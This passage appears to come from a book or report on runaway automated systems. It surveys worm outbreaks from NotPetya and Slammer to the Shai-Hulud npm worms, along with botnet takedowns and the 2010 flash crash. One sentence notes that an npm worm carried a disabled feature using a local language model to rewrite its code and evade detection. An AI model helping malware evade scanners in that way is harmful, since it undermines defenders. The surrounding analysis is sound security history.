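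NotPetya spread too fast for people to respond. Greenberg reports that it took 45 seconds to bring down the network of a large Ukrainian bank and 16 seconds to infect part of a transit hub. Moore and colleagues had calculated that defenders would have minutes or hours to react to worms that search the whole Internet. Inside one company's network, where the worm already had the passwords, even an automatic system would have had only seconds.

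Within hours Amit Serper, a researcher at the security company Cybereason, found that NotPetya would not encrypt a computer that contained a file with a particular name. Like the Purdue folder of 1988, the file protected only the machines on which somebody created it. WannaCry, a worm that had spread six weeks earlier, had a kill switch that one researcher could activate for everybody, but NotPetya had none. Ukrainian police seized M.E.Doc's servers on 4 July, a week after the attack.

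Most victims recovered by rebuilding their systems from backups, and firms without usable backups lost their data permanently. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days, according to its chairman, but it came close to a much longer outage. It kept its user accounts and access rights on about 150 servers and relied on them to back one another up. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

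### Who was responsible, and what it cost

On 15 February 2018 the British government said that the Russian military was responsible for NotPetya. The White House agreed the same day, calling the attack the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. Other allies made similar statements. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia denies involvement, and no court has tested the evidence. However, ESET had already used its own technical evidence to link the attack to a group known for earlier operations against Ukraine.

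The governments' statements leave open whether the attackers wanted foreign victims. Craig Williams, a researcher at Cisco, told Greenberg that the attack was a political message that companies doing business in Ukraine would suffer for it. Cherepanov's analysis gives this some support, because the code hidden in M.E.Doc sent the attackers each customer's official registration number. They could have picked out particular firms, yet they attacked indiscriminately. However, NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the state oil firm Rosneft, which is hard to reconcile with careful planning. The attackers were at least indifferent to where their program went.

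The usual estimate of the loss is $10 billion. Greenberg took it from a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, who had been President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to him. The government has not published the method behind it. Greenberg also listed the losses of six large companies:

| Company | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Merck | $870 million |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | $400 million |
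| Saint-Gobain | $384 million |
| Maersk | $300 million |
| Mondelez | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $129 million |

These add up to about $2.3 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The rest has to come from smaller firms, Ukraine and knock-on losses, such as those of customers with goods stuck in Maersk's ports. That is plausible, but nobody outside the government can check it. Individual losses are uncertain too, since Merck later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. The evidence clearly supports a loss of several billion dollars. The $10 billion figure has a better source than the 10% figure for the Morris worm, but it is still one unpublished estimate that other writers have repeated.

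### Scoring the three cases

The three cases are among the worst on record, which is why investigators documented them thoroughly. The table's entries for intent and scope are based on what the makers appear to have wanted, and its entries for stopping and recovery on what anyone managed to do.

| Test | Morris worm (1988) | Stuxnet (2009–2010) | NotPetya (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Failed. Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, and it overloaded machines. | Mostly passed. It damaged centrifuges, but its discovery ended the secrecy. | Passed in Ukraine. Its makers' wishes for other countries are disputed. |
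| Scope | Mixed. Morris wanted it to spread nationwide, but not to pile up on each machine. | Mixed. The worm spread very widely, probably further than its makers wanted, but the payload stayed dormant elsewhere. | Failed, unless the attackers wanted foreign victims. |
| Stopping | Morris failed. Administrators cleared most sites in two days. | Its makers could not recall it. Patches and antivirus software limited it, and the end date came in 2012. | Failed. It had done most of its damage before anyone could respond. |
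| Recovery | Passed, because the worm destroyed no files. | Mostly passed. Iran replaced its centrifuges. | Partly passed. Firms with backups rebuilt their systems at great cost, and others lost data for good. |

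## Measurements: how fast worms spread and how long they last

Nobody counted the machines that the Morris worm infected, because in 1988 nobody was monitoring the Internet as a whole. By 2001 researchers were monitoring it, and their records show how quickly worms have spread since then, how long they have lasted and which attempts to stop them worked.

### Counting infected machines from outside

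A worm that tries random addresses will often try unused ones. Hardly anyone has a reason to contact an unused address, so most of the traffic sent there comes from worms or from attackers looking for weak machines. Researchers record the traffic sent to large blocks of unused addresses, a setup called a network telescope, and use it to estimate the size of an outbreak across the whole Internet.

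A network telescope has to be large to be useful. A machine infected with Code Red tried about 11 random addresses a second, so it would hit a telescope covering one in 256 of all Internet addresses about every 23 seconds, but one covering one in 65,536 only about every 100 minutes. A telescope of any size would detect almost nothing from worms that don't search at random, such as Stuxnet and NotPetya, which moved through local networks.

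A sinkhole records infected machines no matter how the worm reached them, but it misses any that cannot connect to the Internet. Symantec's count of Stuxnet infections had the same limit.

Telescopes and sinkholes both count Internet addresses, not machines. Many Internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses, so one infected machine can appear under several. Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red* reports that two million addresses sent out that worm between 2 and 16 August 2001, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. The count can also be too low, because the computers in an office often share a single public address and so count as one machine.

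Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, had to correct for both errors when they compared infections in different countries. An Internet customer in Germany typically got a new address every 24 hours, while one in the Netherlands could keep the same address for months, so over a week an infected German computer could look like seven machines and a Dutch one like one. Asghari and his co-authors counted the addresses that appeared in each hour, because few addresses change that quickly. This misses computers that are switched off, so it understates the total, but it allows a fair comparison of trends. They still had to leave out India, where providers put many customers behind shared addresses, and Malaysia, where something was probably blocking the traffic.

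### Code Red and Slammer

On 26 June 2001, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Code Red would use. The first version of the worm, which had a faulty random number generator, appeared on 12 July and did little harm. A corrected version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. At its peak it infected more than 2,000 machines a minute. Moore, Shannon and Brown could not tell how long that rate lasted, because at 16:30 somebody put a filter on a campus router to reduce congestion, and the filter also cut off their main network telescope.

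The outbreak ended at midnight because the worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and flood a White House web address with traffic instead. The White House webmaster avoided the flood by changing the site's numerical address, according to SpaceDaily. The worm started spreading again on 1 August, as programmed, and reached about 275,000 machines by the end of that day.

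People had known for more than a week that the worm would spread again. Moore, Shannon and Brown checked 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day to see how their owners responded. Until the end of July, the number with the patch grew by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the second outbreak. Many owners probably did not know that the warnings applied to them. The number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, which is odd for a worm that attacked web servers, since people rarely switch those off. Moore, Shannon and Brown suspected that many of the machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

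Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

| | Code Red, 19 July 2001 | Slammer, 25 January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch available | 23 days before | about six months before |
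| Machines infected | more than 359,000 | at least 75,000, probably more |
| Published doubling time | about 37 minutes | about 8.5 seconds |
| Time to reach most vulnerable machines | less than 14 hours | less than 10 minutes |
| Response | about a third of infected machines patched by the end of July | many networks filtered its traffic within an hour |

The published doubling times for the Slammer and Code Red worms are probably a little too long. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives 8.5 seconds for Slammer, based on an estimate that each infected machine infected seven others a minute, or one every 8.6 seconds. But newly infected machines start attacking at once, so under the epidemic equation the number doubles in about 70% of that time, or roughly 6 seconds. The 37 minutes published for Code Red is consistent with the same method, and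 the equation gives about 26 minutes. On either calculation, Slammer spread about 260 times as fast as Code Red.

The difference came from how the two worms searched. Code Red tried to connect to each address and spent most of its time waiting for replies, since most addresses did not answer. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that could infect a machine without any reply, so a copy could send packets as fast as its network connection allowed. The average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. After about three minutes, all the copies together were trying 55 million a second, and the worm slowed down only because its own traffic had filled parts of the network.

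Slammer had no payload, but its traffic alone disabled cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. Mistakes in its random number generator confined each copy to a fraction of the Internet's addresses. Many copies therefore never tried an address the researchers were monitoring, so the count of 75,000 infected machines is a minimum. Nobody has identified Slammer's author or found the first infected machine.

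Many networks began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, although it was the middle of the night in the United States. The quarantine simulations of the same year had assumed that administrators would need at least a day. Blocking was unusually easy because few people needed the worm's channel for anything else. It relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. To shrink the outbreak by keeping R below one, defenders would have had to disconnect each infected machine within about 8.6 seconds on average. Staniford and colleagues had predicted worms of this speed the year before. Slammer clearly confirmed Wiener's worry that a machine may finish before people can understand what it is doing.

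### Conficker after its operators left

Slammer's outbreak was over in minutes, but Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, is known for how long it lasted. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, and a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version, from late December, also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords. Conficker made infected machines less likely to receive a fix by turning off Windows updates and antivirus programs and blocking security websites.

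Every day each infected machine calculated the same new list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them. The worm's operators needed to register only one of these to send orders, so defenders had to block all 250. In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to do this daily. The group worked out how the worm produced its lists, registered or blocked the addresses in advance, and pointed many of them to sinkholes.

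The group largely succeeded in cutting the operators off, but in March 2009 it made two small mistakes that let them update part of the botnet to a version that produced 50,000 addresses a day and could pass updates directly between infected machines. In April they used it to install a fake antivirus program, which nearly a million people bought for $50 to $100. Police in several countries arrested members of the ring in 2011.

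The Working Group could not stop the worm from spreading, because copies could infect other machines without receiving commands. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the group had cut off most of the botnet. By then most copies were working as their makers had designed, but no one could direct them.

Asghari and his co-authors used the sinkhole records to measure how quickly owners in 62 countries cleaned up their machines between February 2009 and September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year after the peak, or by half roughly every 18 months. The annual decline was about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. In many countries, infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced the versions of Windows that the worm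 attacked, so the owners of infected computers were apparently less likely than average to upgrade.

### What national clean-up campaigns achieved

Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to speed this up. Germany's, which opened in 2010, collected data on infected computers, notified their owners through their Internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had similar schemes.

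Asghari and his co-authors expected these countries to clean up faster, but found no visible effect on the worm's growth, peak or decline. The difference between these countries' clean-up rates and those of other countries had a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time if the centres had no effect. So few countries had centres that the test could easily have missed a small benefit, though it would probably have detected a large one. Staff in Germany said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before its centre opened, so the study may be a harsher test of that centre than of the others.

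Differences between countries mattered more. Peak infections per vulnerable Windows user were about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of unlicensed software as in countries with low rates, other things being equal. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their software. Peaks were about 2.2 times as high in countries where computing and networks were generally less developed. Together the two factors explained 78% of the variation in peaks. This correlation between countries does not prove that either factor caused infections, but it suggests that automatic updates protect people who would never visit a help centre.

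Internet providers may also have ignored Conficker because the Working Group had already made it harmless. Asghari and his co-authors thought this was a mistake. They compared the addresses in the Conficker and GameoverZeus sinkholes and found that 15% of the addresses from GameoverZeus, a more recent and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was still 6% when they compared the records day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses. A computer that stays infected with an old worm is often open to a new one. Two North American providers that did contact their customers said that some ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

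Later counts suggest that the decline slowed. Nearly seven years after Conficker appeared, DomainTools was still seeing more than 700,000 infected addresses. Mark Bowden, who had written a book about the worm, put the number of infected computers at about 500,000 in a New York Times article, *The Worm That Nearly Ate the Internet* (2019). If the number had fallen by 37% a year from nearly a million in 2014, only about 110,000 would have been left by 2019. These counts come from different methods, so part of the gap may be measurement error. Even so, many machines still carried the worm at least ten years after Microsoft published the patch.

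### Kill switches and uninstall commands

WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, began to spread on the morning of 12 May 2017. It used one of the already patched Windows flaws that NotPetya later used. In England it disrupted at least 81 of 236 hospital trusts, according to Britain's National Audit Office.

That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered. He bought it for $10.69, as he often did with such addresses, to run a sinkhole and count the infections. He learned only later that this had stopped the worm. Each new copy checked the address before doing anything else and quit if it got an answer. Hutchins thought the worm's creators had added the check to keep it from running on researchers' test systems, which often answer requests to any address.

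Hutchins was lucky that the check existed, but he found it because he routinely registered unclaimed addresses. His purchase cost almost nothing and took effect worldwide about seven hours after the outbreak began. It could not restore files that the worm had already encrypted, and it did not protect computers that could not reach the address, such as those in offices that sent all web traffic through an intermediate server. An administrator who blocked the address as suspicious removed the protection from a whole network. Hutchins and his employer had to defend the site for weeks against people who flooded it with traffic, apparently hoping to revive the worm.

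People also altered the worm so that it ignored the kill switch. In August 2018 a variant stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The security company Sophos reported in *WannaCry Aftershock* (2019) that it had blocked more than four million infection attempts in a single month, more than two years after the outbreak. Almost all came from versions that ignored the kill switch. Most of these versions could no longer encrypt files, so they spread without doing much damage. Nobody has stopped WannaCry from spreading, although one person stopped its payload almost everywhere.

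Police shut down the Emotet botnet in a planned operation. Emotet spread mainly through e-mail attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. American prosecutors counted about 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized Emotet's servers, and German police used the botnet's own update system to send out a new version that communicated only with police-controlled servers and was set to uninstall itself on 25 April. The police said the delay gave them time to collect evidence and gave owners time to look for other malicious software, which the uninstaller would not remove.

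Police prepared for two years and the uninstaller appears to have worked, but Emotet was gone for only about ten months. In November 2021 its operators began rebuilding it with the help of another botnet that was still running. An uninstall command can remove every copy that contacts the server, but it can't stop the people who wrote the program from spreading it again.

### The PlugX worm

Police faced a different problem with PlugX, because its operators had already gone. PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers remotely. American authorities say that Mustang Panda, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, used a version that copied itself onto any USB drive plugged into an infected machine. The drives carried it far beyond any plausible target. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* described outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana,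 Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

All copies of this variant reported to a single Internet address, which its operators had given up by September 2023. The French security company Sekoia obtained the address for $7 (The Hacker News, *PlugX Malware*, 2024). *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), by the Sekoia researchers who ran the sinkhole, reports requests from hundreds of thousands of addresses in the first weeks. Six months later, according to SecurityWeek, between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses still contacted it every day, and 2.5 million had done so over that time. The daily figure is the better guide to the number of machines, for the same reason as with Code Red.

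Aimé and Meslay warned that anyone who held the address, or could intercept traffic to it, could send any command to the infected machines. The abandoned worm therefore left tens of thousands of computers open to the next person who paid a few dollars for the address.

PlugX contained a command to delete itself, which could clean a computer but not USB drives, so an old drive could infect the machine again. Sekoia could also have written a program to clean connected drives, but running new code on strangers' computers is riskier. Neither method could reach unplugged drives or computers with no Internet connection. Because both methods would change other people's machines, Sekoia offered to give national authorities the means to use them and let each authority decide.

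France began its operation with the European police agency Europol on 18 July 2024 and expected it to take several months. By the time it was announced, the operation had helped about a hundred victims in France and five other European countries. The FBI, working with the French police, used the self-delete command on American machines. Courthouse News reports that the command erased the files PlugX had created without affecting legitimate files. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

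Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* reports that at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the PlugX server since September 2023. The FBI cleaned fewer than a tenth as many computers, but it may have reached a larger share of the infected machines, since one machine may have used many addresses in 16 months. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that share.

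A shutdown command can leave part of a botnet active even if it reaches almost every machine. In August 2023, someone with the signing key for Mozi, a botnet of household devices that pass instructions directly to one another, sent an update that disabled most of it. Researchers who measured Mozi almost two years later found that a significant part was still active.

### A worm to remove a worm

The Blaster worm began spreading through a Windows flaw on 11 August 2003. A week later another worm, Welchia, entered machines through the same flaw without permission, deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machines. Its author probably meant it to help, and programmed it to remove itself at the start of 2004.

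Welchia looked for new machines to infect by sending short test messages to huge numbers of addresses, and this traffic clogged networks that Blaster had not affected. It slowed Air Canada's check-in desks and took up much of the capacity of the US Navy and Marine Corps network. In September, Welchia shut down the State Department's system for checking visa applicants for several hours. The worm did what it was meant to do on each machine it repaired, but it seriously disrupted the networks connecting them.

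Most of this harm probably came from the method itself. A worm sent to remove another worm has to find the same machines at least as quickly, so it produces at least as much traffic. It also installs patches on machines where nobody has tested them and restarts computers that may be in use. Its author cannot recall it if a patch fails, and owners cannot tell it from a harmful worm.

Good intentions do not make unauthorised access legal. Under the ruling against Morris, a person can be guilty without intending any loss, and this would apply equally to the author of a worm like Welchia. Many other countries have similar laws against unauthorised access.

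Police therefore need a legal basis that private researchers lack. Since December 2016, an American court rule has allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more federal districts. Investigators previously needed a warrant in each district. The FBI obtained nine such warrants for PlugX, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. It told the owners afterwards, through their Internet providers, so most had no chance to object before the government changed their machines. A warrant from a Pennsylvania court gives no authority over a computer in Malta, so each country had to make its own decision.

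The FBI's approach carried less risk than Welchia because it sent one tested command only to machines that had contacted a known server. It also did less, because deleting PlugX does not close the weakness that let it in, and an owner who has not noticed the program for two years is unlikely to be keeping up with patches. Police could install patches too, but each added change raises the chance of breaking something on a machine they have never seen.

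### Shai-Hulud in the npm registry

Since September 2025 a family of worms has spread through npm, a public registry where programmers download ready-made pieces of JavaScript code, called packages. The worm's makers named it Shai-Hulud, after the sandworms in *Dune*. When a programmer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for passwords and access tokens, which let a program act on somebody's behalf. If it finds a token for npm, it adds itself to the packages that person maintains and publishes them as new versions, which other programmers then install. By Spafford's definitions this is partly a virus, since it adds itself to other programs and needs somebody to install them, but people call it a worm because it publishes its copies without help.

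The Shai-Hulud worm spreads along the links between npm packages, some of which have an enormous number of users, so it behaves more like a virus on a network with hubs than like Code Red. The first wave infected about 180 packages, according to Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025). The November wave reached almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 repositories, the online folders where programmers keep their code. CyberScoop reports that the attackers uploaded the first of these packages on a Friday and that Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found them late on Sunday. Detection therefore took about two days, although the repositories were exposed in less than one.

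An imitation worm from February 2026 would have taken longer to detect. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes at least 19 packages whose main stage waited two to four days before running. They also contained a disabled feature that would use a language model on the victim's machine to rewrite the worm's code and avoid detection, a simple version of Cohen's evolving virus.

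The registry's owner, GitHub, has more power to stop such a worm than anybody had against Code Red. It can delete infected versions for everybody, block uploads that match a known worm, and cancel stolen tokens. It also planned to cancel all the registry's older, long-lasting tokens by 9 December 2025. These measures ended each wave but did not prevent the next. On 11 May 2026 attackers took over the automated release process of TanStack, a popular set of packages. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that the attack required no stolen password or token, and that the infected packages carried valid certificates of origin. The certificates correctly recorded that the packages came from TanStack's real release process.

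The next day, the worm's source code appeared on GitHub. The site removed it quickly, but IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* reports that researchers believe people had already made several copies. Anyone with the skills to use the code can now start a new outbreak, and investigators can no longer assume that the original group is behind each one. On 19 May attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages within one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026). If detection had taken as long as it did in November, all of these versions would have been available for two days.

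Akamai (2026), a network and security company, found that some versions of the worm erase the victim's files if a token the worm has stolen is cancelled. Cancelling stolen tokens is the obvious first response, so victims need to know about this behaviour and disconnect or clean the machine first. WannaCry, by contrast, quit if it got an answer from a certain web address.

ChainDrop, a variant that appeared in August 2026, started from the account of one person who maintained several very popular packages. IT Pro and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* (2026) both cite Aikido and report 1,381 affected versions, but IT Pro puts the number of packages at 444 and TechRadar at 868 or more. Together, the affected packages had more than two billion downloads a month. That figure indicates how many machines the worm could have reached, not how many it infected, because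 most downloads are automatic and many fetch older, clean versions.

The makers of Shai-Hulud have mostly got what they wanted, since stolen keys are useful as soon as they leave the victim's machine. Deleting a package does not undo the theft, and each victim has to replace every password and token the worm could have read. The latest known wave was small. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Aikido found a Shai-Hulud payload in four newly published npm releases, 111 days after that payload had last appeared. Researchers had already documented the code, but it still got past the registry's malware scanning.

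## Automated trading: the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and later failures

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour, though nobody had intended either. This happened even though trading programs should be much easier to control than worms such as Code Red and Shai-Hulud, since a trading firm runs its programs on its own computers, knows what they are for and can switch them off.

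*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* is the main account of the crash. The staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published it in September 2010 after nearly five months of work on trading records and interviews. The commissions themselves took no position on its conclusions.

### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

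The crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day. An investor who owns shares can hedge against a fall in the market by selling E-minis, because the sale makes money if the market falls.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 2.5%. By then, offers to buy E-minis at or near the current price had also fallen, from nearly $6 billion that morning to about $2.65 billion.

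At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Reuters identified the company as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas, which did not confirm this. In a statement printed in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed said its managers had sold E-minis to reduce their exposure quickly, because they thought the European crisis was increasingly likely to reach the United States. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold the 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. When the same company made a sale of this size some months earlier, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

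Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. By 2:41 they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. Over the next three minutes they sold about 2,000 of them, competing with the mutual fund's program for the few remaining buyers, and the price fell by about 3%.

At 2:45:13 the fast traders began passing contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

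A safeguard called Stop Logic then automatically paused trading in the E-mini market, which the Chicago Mercantile Exchange runs. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic pauses the market if the waiting orders would move the price more than six index points, or about 0.6%. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but nobody could trade. The exchange reopened the market with an auction at 2:45:33. The price steadied and began to rise, while the mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

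By then the fall had reached shares. Arbitrage traders make money by buying E-minis when they are cheap compared with the shares in the index and simultaneously selling the shares, or a fund that holds them. Their trades spread the selling from Chicago to New York. The Dow dropped 573 points between 2:42 and 2:47, according to the SEC, leaving it 9.16% below the previous day's close.

Individual shares went through a second crisis after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause if prices moved too far, so that staff could check that the data were correct and it was safe to continue. During these pauses, the firms' offers to buy disappeared. Some firms had a duty to quote a price at all times and met it with "stub quotes", such as one cent to buy or $100,000 to sell, which they never expected anyone to accept. When no other quotes were left, the exchanges'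 computers matched investors' orders with the stub quotes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, previously worth about $40, sold for a cent.

Most prices were back to sensible levels by about 3:08. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. According to the regulators' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), about 70% of these securities were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

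### How trading volume sped up the seller

The program sold faster when trading volume rose, and its own sales added to that volume. Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, described the resulting loop in slides titled *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. Fast traders passed contracts around like a "hot potato", and the extra volume made the program sell faster, which probably pushed the price down further.

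Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute with one another, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times in that minute, counting the first sale. Then

volume this minute = 10,000 + *m* × 0.09 × volume last minute

The program hardly affects its own speed if its buyers keep their contracts, in which case *m* is 1, but it has a greater effect if fast traders pass each contract on.

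| Times each contract changes hands | Volume per minute settles at | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 11,000 | 76 minutes |
| 6 | about 21,700 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 100,000, if the sale lasts long enough | 16 minutes |
| 12 | no limit | 11 minutes |

The volume keeps growing once *m* exceeds 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11, because each 100 contracts traded then lead to more than 100 in the next minute. An outbreak grows in the same way when each infected machine infects more than one other. A seller would have broken the loop by telling the program to stop below a certain price or to take at least three hours.

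The example is much simpler than the real market, where *m* changed from second to second and depended on the price, but its main feature matches the record. Selling 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume means that about 833,000 changed hands, or roughly 44,000 a minute for the 19 minutes the program ran.

### Rival explanations

CME Group, the exchange's owner, objected the day after the regulators' staff published their report. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. It called the sale legitimate hedging in a market that was already deteriorating, and maintained that its markets had "functioned properly" all day.

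Those percentages are correct but are a poor measure of the sale's effect, because volume counts a contract every time it changes hands. A large seller needs enough buyers who will keep what they buy. According to the staff report, the longer-term investors who were selling between 2:32 and 2:45 sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought. The program accounted for about 35,000 of those, or over 40%. The longer-term investors who were buying took only about 50,000, which left about 30,000 for other traders to absorb.

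The timing of the program's sales better supports the exchange's account. The program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45, at about 2,700 a minute. It must then have sold the other 40,000 in the five or six minutes after the pause, at roughly 7,000 a minute, while the price was rising because buyers had come back. Heavy selling alone therefore can't have caused the fall.

The data company Nanex argued that the program could not have pushed the price down, since it only offered contracts at a stated price and waited for buyers. Two finance researchers, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, examined the program's trades and found that only half its orders worked this way, while the other half sold at whatever price was available.

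Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) produced the most detailed study of the fast traders, *The Flash Crash*. They used the exchange's confidential records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, with the account on each side. They first identified the firms that usually traded a lot and held small positions, and then checked whether those firms behaved differently during the crash. The slower market makers did, but the busiest firms, the high-frequency traders, did not. On 6 May, as in normal conditions, the high-frequency traders tended to buy just before the price rose and sell just before it fell.

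Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program had to sell. Kyle concluded in his slides that the fast traders were too small to have caused or prevented the crash, although they softened the fall in the first minutes and worsened it later. The regulators' account of the E-mini market relied partly on an early draft of the Kirilenko study, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The study covers only futures, so it can't explain why Accenture shares traded at a cent.

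In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with 22 counts including fraud and manipulation. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, in order to mislead others about supply and demand. On 6 May 2010 his program kept large sell orders just above the market price for more than two hours, moving them whenever the price came close. At times they made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders. The case rests on records of orders, which include offers that never became trades. When the regulators' staff reported in 2010, one analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* took their findings to mean that "there was no market manipulation".

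The CFTC claimed only that Sarao had contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. He switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, neither of which required prosecutors to prove that he had caused the crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin tested whether his orders could have caused it in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), using detailed records of the E-mini order book. They concluded that the state of the market and the way the mutual fund sold its contracts were enough to produce the crash, and that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have done so.

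In response to the charges, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash and said regulators had reached the same conclusion. The 2010 staff report contradicts this, since it traces the first wave of selling to an E-mini order.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, attribute much of the damage to a breakdown in arbitrage. A large seller in Chicago normally benefits from buyers in New York, because arbitrage traders buy the cheap futures and sell the matching fund. If those traders withdraw, the seller has to rely on buyers in Chicago alone, and selling costs much more. Writing for INSEAD Knowledge, one of the two compared the breakdown to the faint tremors that precede an earthquake. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive, and it comes from one event.

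Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the crash. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara reported in 2011 that a measure of one-sided trading had been abnormal for hours beforehand. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko recalculated it and found that it peaked after the crash.

Most of these accounts are compatible. Researchers broadly agree that a large, careless sale met a market with few buyers, that fast traders amplified the fall but did not start it, and that links between markets spread it to shares. They still disagree about how much each factor mattered and whether Sarao's orders had any noticeable effect. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, came close to today's view in *Crash Cart* (2010), where he wrote that there was "no one culprit".

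### Who was in control

Every program in the E-mini market appears to have followed its instructions. The mutual fund's program sold at the rate its users had chosen, and the fast traders' programs kept their holdings small. Nobody intended the combined result, not even Sarao, who wanted small, repeated price movements that he could trade on. The market therefore failed the test of intent. It also failed the test of scope, because a hedge in one futures contract led to absurd prices for hundreds of shares and funds.

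Waddell & Reed could have stopped its program at any time in those 19 minutes, but the program ran until it had sold everything. Wiener had argued that a switch is useful only to somebody who knows when to use it. The firm had little reason to think the program was faulty, since it was doing what it was meant to do.

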